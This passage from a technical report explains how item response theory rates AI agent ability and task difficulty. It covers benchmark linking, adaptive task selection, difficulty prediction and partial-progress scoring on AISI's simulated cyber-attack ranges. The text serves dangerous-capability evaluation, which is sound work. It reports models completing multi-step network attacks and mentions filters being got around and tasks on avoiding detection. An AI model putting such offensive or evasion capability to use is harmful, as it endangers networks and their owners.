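3. Use the line to predict human times for tasks on the other benchmarks.

The straight line fits METR's tasks well, with an R² of 0.81, which means that difficulty accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. Human time increases 2.26-fold with each unit of difficulty, so a task 3 units harder than a one-hour task would take a person about 11.5 hours. The R² is close to the 80% that Kwa and colleagues found using average success rates, and it needs the same caution, because the tasks take people anywhere from seconds to many hours.

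On Cybench, the set of hacking challenges by Zhang and colleagues, the predictions were within a factor of two of the first-solve time for 92.3% of the tested tasks. Cybench has 40 challenges, so that must be 12 of 13, 24 of 26 or 36 of 39. However, the R² was only 0.45. Either the tested tasks had fairly similar human times, so a factor of two covered much of the spread, or the few misses were large.

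The predictions were still better than two simpler alternatives. Predictions based on average success rates instead of IRT difficulties substantially underestimated how long people needed. Estimates by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 from the task descriptions put the tasks in roughly the right order but were consistently too high.

For evaluators of hard tasks, the main limitation is that *BRIDGE* left out every Cybench challenge that no model had solved, because the difficulty estimates would have been unreliable. That was sensible, but these evaluators most want to know the difficulty of those challenges, and the 92.3% doesn't measure the method's accuracy on them.

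The method can also convert an agent's ability into a time horizon. It gave the top-ranked model of late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, a horizon of about two hours, and found that horizons doubled roughly every six months. METR had measured 5 hours 20 minutes for the same model, with a confidence interval starting at 2 hours 50 minutes. The estimates may differ because the *BRIDGE* data on that model came only from SWE-bench Verified, where most of the predicted human times are under an hour. The similar growth rate gives some support to METR's trend, but the two results aren't fully independent because the conversion uses METR's human times.

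### Linking benchmarks through shared models

IRT can compare two AI models that have never taken the same test, provided that something connects the tests. Suppose model P scores 50% on benchmark X, model R scores 50% on benchmark Y, and model Q scores 80% on X and 20% on Y. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1:

1. Q's log odds are 1.39 on X and −1.39 on Y, so Y is 2.77 units harder than X.
2. P's log odds on X are zero, so P is 1.39 units below Q.
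3. R's log odds on Y are zero, so R is 1.39 units above Q.
4. R is therefore 2.77 units above P, and would be expected to score 94% on X.

The link between the two benchmarks depends entirely on Q. If Q's developer had trained it on questions like those in X, its score on X would be too high for its general ability, which would make Y look too hard and R too capable. Shared tasks can link benchmarks in the same way, for example when an evaluator keeps some old tasks in a new, harder suite. In either case, the shared results need to be well above 0% and well below 100%. A score of zero on Y shows only that Y is hard for that model, so it can't be used to estimate the difference in difficulty between the two benchmarks.

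Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and it became the basis of Epoch's Capabilities Index. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now draws on 41 benchmarks. Because it links easy old benchmarks to hard new ones, it can track progress over a longer period than any single benchmark can.

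The links are weakest at the hard end. Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks were well beyond the best models of late 2025, but thought these estimates were probably too high. Few models had done well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores were on the flat bottom of the curve, where a large change in difficulty barely changes the expected score. This is a milder form of the problem with unsolved tasks.

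### Separating the model from its scaffold

Agents are harder to link than language models because different leaderboards rarely test the same combination of model and scaffold. The models and the scaffolds overlap much more often when considered separately. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, therefore split the agent's ability into two parts:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ(model) + θ(scaffold) − b.

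Fitting this formula to four coding benchmarks gave the scaffold ForgeCode an ability of 0.77 and Terminus 2 an ability of −0.49. The gap of 1.26 means that swapping Terminus 2 for ForgeCode would multiply the odds of success by about 3.5, raising a 50% chance to 78%. The formula can also predict results for combinations of model and scaffold that nobody has run, as long as the data include the model with another scaffold and the scaffold with another model.

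Ge and colleagues tested such predictions on SWE-bench Verified. When comparing a successful run with a failed one, the formula gave the successful run the higher probability 93% of the time. Using only each task's average success rate gave 85%, and an ordinary IRT model fitted to all the results reached 95%. Adding the two abilities therefore seems to work well on these benchmarks.

The individual scaffold ratings are less reliable, because 46 of the 72 scaffolds appeared only once in the data. If a scaffold appears with only one model, a good result could mean that the scaffold is good in general or that it suits that model well. The second explanation may become more common as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds, and Ge and colleagues warn that simple addition may then stop working. An attacker might also build a new scaffold for the purpose, and the formula would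 have no rating for it. Like *BRIDGE*, Ge and colleagues' combined fit left out the tasks that no agent had solved.

### A complete case: repairing insecure code

In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) applied the Rasch model to results from 11 agents that each attempted 250 tasks four times. The tasks test defence rather than attack. In each one, the agent gets a real software project into which the researchers have inserted security flaws, but isn't told what the flaws are or where to find them. It passes if its repair blocks the attacks and the software still works.

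Since every agent attempted every task equally often, the Rasch abilities put the agents in the same order as their pass rates. The fit adds a common scale for agents and tasks. On that scale, the agents formed three groups:

| Group | Chance on the task of median difficulty | Ability relative to that task | Chance on a task 1.21 units harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra | 77% | 1.21 | 50% |
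| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.7 | 61% | 0.45 | 32% |
| The other five agents | 42% | −0.32 | 18% |

The first column of percentages comes from Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, and the last two come from the Rasch formula. An evaluator can do the same calculation for any task once the fit has placed it on the scale.

The fitted model places 66 tasks above the ability of the strongest agent, so it predicts that this agent would solve each of them less than half the time. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the data and refitted the model, the number fell between 48 and 78 in 95% of cases. For 20 of the tasks, every attempt by every agent failed. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues plot these tasks at finite difficulties without explaining what kept the values finite. The missing detail hardly affects the count of 66, because 44 failures and no successes would place a task above the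 strongest agent under any reasonable prior. But the plot can't show whether a slightly better agent would solve these 20 tasks or only a much better one would.

Attempts blocked by a safety filter also counted as failures, so a task can look technically harder than it is because some models refuse to do it. Refusals are likely to be more common in tests of dangerous capabilities, where they could make a task look much harder than it would be for someone who had got around the filter.

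### Where the assumptions fail

These models use a single number to describe an agent's ability. Ho and colleagues checked how well this works by comparing actual scores with the scores their fitted model predicted. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. One number still predicted most scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks that had more than 25 scores.

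On CWE-bench, the leading agent varied by class of security flaw. This could also be evidence of separate abilities, but the leader would probably have varied often by chance, because the top four agents were within three percentage points of each other overall and each class had only 17 to 40 tasks.

For dangerous capabilities, the models that a general scale describes poorly matter more than how well the scale fits on average. Epoch AI warns that its index may give a low score to a highly specialised model that is very capable in its own field. A model that was mediocre at most things but excellent at breaking into networks could look harmless on a general scale. Evaluators can fit a separate scale for each relevant skill, or use a multidimensional version of IRT that estimates several abilities for each agent. Both approaches need more data, and neither can detect a skill that no task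 in the set requires.

IRT also assumes that results are independent once ability and difficulty are known, so an agent's success on one task shouldn't help predict its success on another. Milestones within one run break this assumption. If an agent gets stuck at the first of ten milestones in a chain, it fails all ten. Counting these as ten separate tasks treats one failure as ten pieces of evidence. In the extreme case, where all ten always pass or fail together, this makes the margin of error about three times too small. It also tends to exaggerate the tasks' discrimination, because the results are linked.

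*BRIDGE* has this problem with its data from MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. It counts three outcomes of each competition as separate tasks: submitting a valid entry, scoring above the median and winning a medal. This usefully gives graded difficulties from one task, and medals came out as much harder than valid entries. But an agent that doesn't submit a valid entry can't achieve either of the other outcomes, so the 38 competitions provide much less information than 114 independent tasks would. Ge and colleagues point to two extensions of IRT, the graded response model and the partial credit model, that accept a graded score instead of a pass or fail. An evaluator could use either model to treat the number of milestones reached in a run as one result.

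Repeated attempts at a task may not be independent either. The Rasch fit to CWE-bench assumes that an agent has the same chance of success on all four attempts at a task. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had similar abilities, so they should have had mixed results on a similar number of tasks, but Opus had them on 66 tasks and Astra on only 44. That difference is probably too large to be due to chance alone. Astra seems more likely than Opus to solve a task either reliably or not at all, which a single ability number doesn't capture.

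The last weakness is that the agents tested can have similar strengths and blind spots. Unlike simple failure rates, IRT accounts for how strong the agents are overall, but it can still mistake a shared blind spot for difficulty. In *BRIDGE*, at least seven of the agents tested on SWE-bench Verified are versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in various scaffolds. If that model is unusually bad at a certain kind of bug, all seven will tend to fail on it, and the fit will rate those bugs as hard in general.

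A new model with different training may solve a task rated hard but fail tasks rated easier. To see how likely this is, an evaluator can estimate difficulties from one developer's models and check whether they predict which tasks another developer's models fail. If they don't, the ratings reflect the models used to estimate them more than the tasks, and they are a poor guide to which tasks the next model will fail.

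## Choosing tasks that tell agents apart

An evaluator can use difficulty ratings to choose which tasks to run. A task that an agent is almost certain to pass or fail costs as much to run as any other, but its result hardly changes the estimate of the agent's ability. With item response theory, the evaluator can calculate how precisely a set of tasks will measure ability before running them.

### The information in one task

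In the Rasch model, the chance of success, p, depends only on the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. The information one attempt gives about ability, called Fisher information, is p(1 − p). It peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls towards zero as success becomes very likely or very unlikely. Information from separate tasks adds up. If the total is I, the standard error of the ability estimate (the typical size of its error) is about 1/√I.

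Twenty tasks with exactly the agent's level of difficulty have a total information of 20 × 0.25 = 5, so the standard error is 1/√5, or 0.45 units. If all 20 tasks are three units too hard, the agent has a 4.7% chance on each. The information per task falls to 0.045, the total is 0.90 and the standard error is 1.05. The evaluator would need about 5.5 times as many of these tasks to get the same precision:

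| Units by which the task is too hard | Chance of success | Information | Tasks needed for an error of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 20 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.197 | 25 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.105 | 48 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.045 | 111 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.018 | 283 |

A task that is too easy for an agent gives as much information as one that is too hard by the same amount. For an agent with a one-hour time horizon and a slope of 1 on METR's curve, three units of difficulty correspond to a factor of e³, or about 20, in human time, so a task that takes people about 20 hours is three units too hard.

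The formula also overstates the value of hard tasks, because it's an approximation that works well only when the results include a fair number of both successes and failures. An agent given 20 tasks that are three units too hard has a 38% chance of failing them all, in which case the results put no lower limit on its ability.

An agent often passes or fails every attempt at the same task, as GPT-5's results on METR's tasks showed. After a few attempts at such a task, more attempts add almost no information, so an evaluator with a larger budget usually learns more by adding tasks. The Rasch model doesn't capture this pattern, because in it ten attempts at one task give as much information as one attempt at each of ten equally hard tasks.

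When tasks also differ in discrimination, a, the information becomes a²p(1 − p). A task with twice the discrimination of a Rasch task gives four times the information about an agent at its level, but less than a quarter as much about an agent three units away. Highly discriminating tasks therefore work very well when the evaluator already knows roughly how able the agent is, but they have to be closer together on the scale to avoid gaps.

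### Spreading tasks from today's agents to the goal

A Rasch task's information, added up over the whole ability scale, is always exactly 1, however hard the task is. Choosing different tasks therefore can't increase the total. It only changes which agents the test measures well. If the tasks are evenly spread, with n per unit of difficulty, the standard error is about 1/√n except near the ends of the difficulty range. Five tasks per unit give a standard error of about 0.45.

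Say that today's best agent has an ability of 0, the target goal has a difficulty of 6, and the evaluator can afford 70 tasks. The table shows the standard error that four possible sets would give for today's agent, for an agent halfway to the goal, and for one that achieves the goal half the time:

| How the 70 tasks are spread | Ability 0 | Ability 3 | Ability 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at difficulty 0 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 2.41 |
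| 35 at 0 and 35 at 6 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 10 at each of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 5 at 0, 10 at 1, 20 each at 2 and 3, and 5 each at 4, 5 and 6 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

The first set is the most precise for today's agent but close to useless for an agent near the goal. Evaluators often use something like the second set, combining an existing benchmark with a few attempts at the whole goal. It measures agents well at both ends, but for an agent halfway to the goal it would need three times as many tasks to match the precision of the even spread. An agent could improve a lot in that middle range without the evaluator learning much about its progress.

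I think the fourth set is the sensible default in most programmes. The design rule is therefore to spread the tasks over difficulty strata from what today's agents solve up to the target goal, leave no stratum empty, and put the spare tasks in the strata the next agents are likely to reach.

The upper strata still need some tasks because agents can move through the whole difficulty range quickly. Scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months, a gain of between six and seven units if all its problems were equally hard.

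The upper strata also take the most work to fill. With a slope of 1, each unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by 2.7, so a task six units above a one-hour task takes about 400 hours, or ten working weeks. METR's suite, whose longest tasks take about 30 hours, would cover a little over half of those six units. No agent has solved the hardest tasks, so the evaluator has to place them by human time or expert judgement at first and move them as results come in.

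A cheaper rule is to keep only tasks of medium difficulty. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposed running new agents only on tasks that earlier agents passed 30% to 70% of the time. Tasks in this range provide at least 84% of the maximum information. The proposal was meant to save money, since one set of agent evaluations on nine benchmarks had cost about $40,000. The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and preserved the ranking of agents well.

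Predicted rankings held up much better than predicted scores when Ndzomga tested agents whose scaffold was missing from the earlier data. The best selection methods still ordered about 90% of pairs of agents correctly, but the share of the variation in scores that they could predict fell to 65%, from 90% in the easiest test. Rankings are enough for a leaderboard, but judging whether an agent has crossed a danger threshold requires measuring how capable it is. The filter also discards every task that few earlier agents could solve, and evaluators will need those tasks for the next agents. Ndzomga recommends returning to the full benchmark when capabilities change significantly.

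### Choosing tasks during the test

A fixed set has to serve every agent, so many of its tasks will be too easy or too hard for any particular one. The even spread in the table gives an agent only 36% to 54% of the information that 70 perfectly matched tasks would. Adaptive testing, which exams such as the GRE use for people, recovers some of the difference by choosing each task in light of the results so far. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied it to language models:

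1. Fit an IRT model to earlier models' results to get each question's difficulty and discrimination.
2. Start with a neutral estimate of the new model's ability.
3. Ask the unused question with the most information at that estimate.
4. Re-estimate the ability from all the answers so far, and return to step 3.
5. Stop when the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.

If the prior for an agent's ability is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, success on a Rasch task of difficulty 0 raises the ability estimate from 0 to 0.40. The next task would then have a difficulty of about 0.40, and failing it would lower the estimate to 0.07.

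Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six language models at many points during their training. They checked how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. With ten random questions and ordinary percentage scores, the prediction was off by 20.0 places on average. Scoring random questions with IRT reduced this error to 14.1, and adding adaptive selection reduced it to 10.1. With 500 questions, the error was 9.1 places for random questions with ordinary scores and 8.3 for IRT with adaptive selection. Adaptive selection therefore helps most when the test has few questions.

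The number of questions needed also varied during training. Hofmann and colleagues stopped one test when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. This took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through, so any fixed number would have been more than necessary early on or too few to reach that precision midway.

The gains for agents have been more modest. Ge and colleagues estimated the abilities of 30 model-scaffold combinations on SWE-bench Verified, starting from the separate abilities of the model and the scaffold. This starting estimate, made before the agent had attempted any task, was as accurate as an estimate from about ten randomly selected tasks. By about 40 tasks, random and adaptive selection did equally well.

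*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a longer-lasting advantage for adaptive selection on tasks where agents find and repair security flaws. For models that had played no part in building or rating the tasks, adaptive selection needed 140 tasks to reach a set level of precision, while random selection needed 181. This 23% saving is worthwhile when tasks are expensive, but it won't make an unaffordable evaluation affordable.

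Selection can only draw on tasks that already exist, so Luo and colleagues also generated new ones. Their system looks for the ability level with the largest "information gap", the share of agents near that level divided by the information that existing tasks provide there. A team of AI agents then builds tasks of about that difficulty, adjusting features such as the size of the program and the number of flaws. Starting from 150 tasks, the system needed 244 in total to shrink the largest gap by 70%, compared with 328 when it chose what to build at random.

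Controlling difficulty this way is still imprecise. The final pool had 353 tasks, and no agent passed more than 28.33% of its runs, so most tasks were too hard for every agent tested. The gap formula also counts only existing agents, so it gives almost no weight to the region near a distant goal. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities could replace that count with a forecast of where the next agents will be.

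Adaptive selection is least reliable at the frontier. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no earlier model has answered all get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger new model will quickly reach these questions, and the method then has no basis for choosing among them. Bad luck at the start can also distort selection. In *AgentCAT* (2026), a study of adaptive testing for students, a few early mistakes could lower the ability estimate so much that the standard method kept choosing exercises that were too easy. Starting with a fixed batch across several strata reduces this risk and lets agents work on long tasks in parallel.

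### Why the most informative tasks can make a poor set

*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing tasks on four versions of SWE-bench. The simpler way is to take the most informative tasks from the whole benchmark. The paper's own method, stratified selection, divides the tasks into difficulty bins by the pass rates of earlier agents, gives each bin a share of the budget in proportion to its size, and takes the most informative tasks within each bin. The new agent attempts only those tasks, and the fitted model predicts its score on the whole benchmark.

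Using 10% of the tasks, stratified selection predicted full scores with an average error of 4.1 percentage points. Taking the most informative tasks overall raised the error to 17.6 points but affected the ranking of agents much less, with about 91% of pairs in the right order instead of 94%. Duan and colleagues explain that choosing purely by information tends to select tasks that are too hard and too similar to one another. That may not be the whole explanation, because choosing tasks from clusters of similar pass rates should also spread them over the range, yet the error was almost as large, at 17.1 points.

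Choosing tasks by their information can also concentrate a test on one skill. Suppose there are 60 tasks about exploiting websites with a discrimination of 1.5, and 40 tasks about avoiding detection with a discrimination of 0.8, all at the agent's level. Each website task has information of 0.56 and each detection task 0.16, so the 20 most informative tasks are all about websites. The standard error will look small, but only because the formula assumes that both kinds of task measure the same ability. The result would be misleading for an agent that is good at one and poor at the other.

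Coverage must therefore be required separately from difficulty. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) separates the two for agents that use software tools, and measures coverage by how much tasks differ in the sequences of tool calls they need. For a dangerous capability, the evaluator can first set a minimum number of tasks for each component of the goal, then spread each component's tasks over the difficulty strata. The evaluator can then use information only to choose between tasks in the same component and stratum.

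*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) notes that the pass rate on tasks chosen to be informative may not match the pass rate on the full benchmark. If adaptive selection works well, a weak agent and a strong one will both pass about half of the tasks they are given. The evaluator should therefore report the agent's estimated ability, or the score that ability implies on a fixed set of tasks.

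A simple way to estimate an agent's overall success rate cheaply is to sort tasks into categories, by features such as type and length, and take one from each in turn. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) compared this with 13 other ways of choosing tasks without using any agent's results, on ten agent benchmarks. With a budget of 20% of the tasks, it was the most accurate method on five of the benchmarks. For one agent on SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the cost from $225 to $47 and gave an estimate 0.8 points from the true success rate.

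When a language model picked the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it judged hardest, one agent failed 91.7% of them, compared with 64.5% of randomly chosen tasks. Choosing tasks this way is useful for studying what goes wrong, but not for measuring ability. If the tasks within each set were equally hard, each task the model picked would provide only a third as much information about the agent's ability as a randomly chosen one.

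### Predicting difficulty before any run

Language models can judge a task's difficulty from its description, so an evaluator may be able to rate candidate tasks before any agent has tried them. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, estimate that rating 100 tasks by running each one ten times would take about 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), while their predictions would take about 4 million.

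Ge and colleagues predicted the difficulty of coding tasks from the problem statement, the existing code, the tests that check the answer and a reference solution. They converted this material into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text, and into 15 grades that a language model gave on questions such as how much specialist knowledge the task requires. They then fitted a linear formula from these numbers to the IRT difficulties of tasks that agents had already attempted, and used it to predict the difficulty of the rest.

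They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful attempt has a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failed one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the table, the baseline ignores the task and uses only the average success rate of the agent or its model. The upper bound uses difficulties fitted to all the results, including those withheld from the predictor.

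| Benchmark | Baseline | Task features | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| SWE-bench Pro, with no results from it | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
| GSO, with no results from it | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

The features help, but they close only 30% to 54% of the gap between the baseline and the upper bound when the predictor has data from other tasks in the same benchmark. On a new benchmark they close about 30%, and Ge and colleagues call those predictions a coarse first estimate.

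The most useful material varied by benchmark. On GSO, which tests whether agents can make programs faster, leaving out the reference solution lowered the AUC of the language model's grades from 0.774 to 0.728. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the problem statement alone worked almost as well as all the material together. Predictions would be most useful for the hardest tasks, but they could also be weakest there because an evaluator may not have a reference solution.

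### Why a high AUC can mislead

The baselines in the table already score around 0.7 without any information about which tasks are hard. To see how this happens, take a strong agent that passes 8 of 10 tasks and a weak one that passes 2 of the same 10. A predictor that gives every task the same difficulty will always give the strong agent the higher probability. There are 10 successes and 10 failures, which make 100 pairs:

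- In 64 pairs, the strong agent succeeded and the weak one failed, so the predictor is right.
- In 32 pairs, both attempts are by the same agent, so the predictor gives them equal probabilities. Each tie counts as half.
- In 4 pairs, the weak agent succeeded and the strong one failed, so the predictor is wrong.

The AUC is (64 + 16)/100, or 0.80, although the predictor uses no information about the tasks. Krsteski and Meyer found the same effect in real results from 17 benchmarks. Assigning all tasks the same difficulty produced an AUC of 0.715. Assigning each task the average difficulty of its benchmark produced 0.806, even though this can't rank tasks within a benchmark. The IRT difficulties themselves reached only 0.937.

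A better test compares the predicted order of the tasks with their measured order inside each benchmark. Krsteski and Meyer did this for 5,230 tasks using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Their most distinctive feature was a language model's uncertainty about each next token in a text about the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote this text, setting out its reasoning about the task without attempting it. A smaller model then read the text and, at each token, gave a probability to every possible next token. The entropy of those probabilities, −Σ p log p, is zero when one token has probability 1 and 1.39 when four tokens each have probability 1/4.

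| What the predictor used | Other tasks from the benchmark known | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task text | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Entropy | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features together | 0.399 | 0.225 |

Entropy was the best single kind of feature, but weak by itself. The full set added entropy from four more models, measures of how much the models disagreed, embeddings, and facts about each task and benchmark. In a second set of fits, the predictor ordered 68% of task pairs correctly on familiar benchmarks (correlation 0.454) and 60% on new ones (correlation 0.277), compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation also varied a lot between new benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.26, so the predictions were probably worthless on some of them.

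### What the predictions are good enough for

If the correlation of 0.399 behaves like an ordinary correlation, the prediction reduces the typical error in estimating a task's difficulty by only about 8%, compared with assuming that the task is average for its benchmark. With a correlation of 0.225, the reduction is under 3%. Such predictions are too imprecise to support a claim that an agent has passed a task of a certain difficulty, especially one near a danger threshold.

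The predictions are more useful for sorting a large number of candidates. If difficulties roughly follow a bell curve, the tenth of tasks that the predictor rates hardest would be about 0.7 standard deviations harder than average on a familiar benchmark, and about 0.4 on a new one. An evaluator with 500 draft tasks and a shortage of hard ones could therefore use the predictions to decide which to finish and test first. A wrong prediction at that stage wastes some work but doesn't affect the final result, as long as the evaluator measures the difficulty before relying on it. (Large prediction errors can also point to broken tasks, which is part of checking the ratings.)

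The same mathematics applies to measuring a new task's difficulty as to measuring an agent's ability. An attempt by an agent of known ability provides p(1 − p) units of information about the task's difficulty, where p is the agent's chance of success. Twenty attempts by agents whose ability roughly matches the difficulty therefore give a standard error of 0.45, while 20 attempts by agents three units too weak give 1.05. A pilot should use several agents of different abilities so that some are likely to be close to the task's level.

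## Running the tasks and scoring partial progress

An agent's score depends on the conditions of the run as well as on the tasks. Before starting, the evaluator has to decide how many attempts the agent gets, how much it may spend on each, which tools it has, whether it learns that an answer was wrong, and what happens when it gets stuck. Each choice can push scores towards the floor or the ceiling:

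| Choice | How it can create a floor | How it can create a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | A rare success never appears | One success in many attempts counts as a pass, so most agents pass |
| Token or money budget | The agent runs out before it can finish the longest tasks | Every strong agent has enough to solve everything |
| Tools | The agent lacks something a real attacker would have | A tool does the hard part |
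| Feedback | The agent stops at its first wrong answer | The agent keeps guessing until it is right |
| Missed milestone | The run ends and the later steps go untested | The evaluator supplies the missing result and still gives full credit |

### Two simulated networks

AISI has built two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attacks. "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network, with about 20 machines in four segments, and the attack on it has 32 steps. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system, and the attack on it has 7 steps. In both, the agent starts with access to the network. The ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended real network because they have no defenders and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alerts.

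*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne et al., 2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, with budgets of 10 million to 100 million tokens per run. No run completed either range, so every model would have scored zero on a pass/fail measure, but the models differed in how many steps they completed. With 10 million tokens on the corporate network, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three.

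That paper appeared in March 2026. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first completions of the corporate range, in 3 of 10 runs. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, as many as the best single run in the March paper. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed the corporate range in 6 of 10 runs and the industrial one in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate range in 3 of 10 runs.

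Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three completions are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with one from about 26% to 88%. If the April and May versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, their results would differ by at least three completions about a quarter of the time.

The longer trend is clearer, with the corporate range going from no completions to nearly too easy in about four months. In July, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published results from joint tests with AISI. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps, and the best completion rate was 7 in 10.

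### Steps, hours and the furthest point

The best run in the March paper completed 22 of 32 steps, or 69%. Folkerts and colleagues estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for these steps, or 43% of the 14 hours needed for the whole range. That averages about 16 minutes for each of the first 22 steps and about 48 minutes for each of the last ten. Counting every step equally therefore overstates how much of the work the run completed, measured in expert time.

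An evaluator can correct for this by weighting each step by its human time, but the score then depends on the time estimates. AISI later raised its estimate for the whole range by six hours, to 20. The same run did 30% of the work if the extra hours all belong to the last ten steps, but 60% if they all belong to the first 22. Weighting by human time can also overstate the difficulty of steps that are slow for people but easy for agents.

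A third option is to report the furthest point the agent reached. AISI's charts of the corporate range mark nine named milestones, the last of which is full control of the network, according to The Decoder. In a strict chain, the furthest step and the number of completed steps are the same. They differ when an agent finds a way around a step. Suppose a range has six steps that take a person 10, 10, 20, 20, 60 and 240 minutes:

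| Run | Steps completed | Share of steps | Share of human time | Furthest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 67% | 17% | 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 and 5 | 67% | 28% | 5 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 83% | 33% | 5 |

Run B got past step 4 by another route, so it is as close to the goal as run C. Only the last column shows this, but it doesn't show that step 6 takes twice as long as the other five steps combined. For a dangerous goal, the best main score is probably the furthest point reached, reported alongside the human time needed for the remaining steps. The plain step count is most useful for comparing weak agents.

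An average score can also hide whether an agent completed the most important step. CAISI's tests included ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for a series of milestones. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. But Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious milestone, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

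Averaging over runs causes a similar problem. In April, Mythos Preview completed three of its ten runs, and those three accounted for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged under 18. On the same range, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, but Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run in ten and Opus 4.6 never did. With so few runs, the evaluator can publish the furthest point reached in each one.

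### When a run gets stuck

Mythos Preview failed to complete the industrial range in April, but AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. The result therefore provided little evidence about whether the model could attack industrial equipment.

The evaluator shouldn't record steps that a run never reached as failures. If ten runs all stop at step 3 of 7, there are ten results for step 3 and none for steps 4 to 7. If six of ten runs reach step 8 and three of those complete it, the success rate on step 8 is 50%, not 30%. Even 50% may be too high for a typical run, because the runs that got that far may have left the network in a better state for step 8.

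The reason for a stall can also be unclear. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the corporate range and then stalled. The record of steps can't show whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan.

When an agent gets stuck, an evaluator can learn more by helping it continue. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes AISI staff suggesting things to try between an agent's actions as it worked on a hacking challenge. This gives a qualitative idea of how close the agent is to a solution. A more repeatable method is to supply the result of the missed step, such as a password, and let the agent carry on. If it then completes everything else, that step was the only obstacle.

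The evaluator should give help only after the agent has used its full budget without it, because some agents get past a difficult step late in a run. The evaluator should set the rule for giving help before the run and report the steps completed with and without help separately, for example "11 steps unaided, then 9 more after one supplied result". A total of 20 would hide that the agent couldn't have got there alone.

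### How scores rise with the budget

Folkerts and colleagues found that performance rose log-linearly with the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The figures for Opus 4.6 fit this, since adding 59% to its 9.8 steps gives 15.6, and AISI later published an average of 16 at 100 million tokens. For this model, the tenfold increase added about six steps, or a little under two per doubling.

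Completing the remaining steps by using more tokens would be expensive. If the trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need about 70 billion tokens per run to average 32 steps. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run with this model at roughly $85, so each of these runs would cost nearly $60,000. The cost could be even higher because the last ten steps are longer. A newer model later completed the range within the original 100 million tokens.

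AISI's *More compute, more capability* offers an explanation for the steady rise. For each of 289 software and cyber tasks, AISI looked at the fewest tokens any agent had needed to succeed. This minimum grew with the time the task takes a human, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one, and AISI estimates billions for week-long work. Each increase in the token budget therefore lets agents solve another group of longer tasks. The relationship is loose, however, since the newer Mythos Preview solved cyber tasks that take humans 8 to 12 hours with at most 2.5 million tokens.

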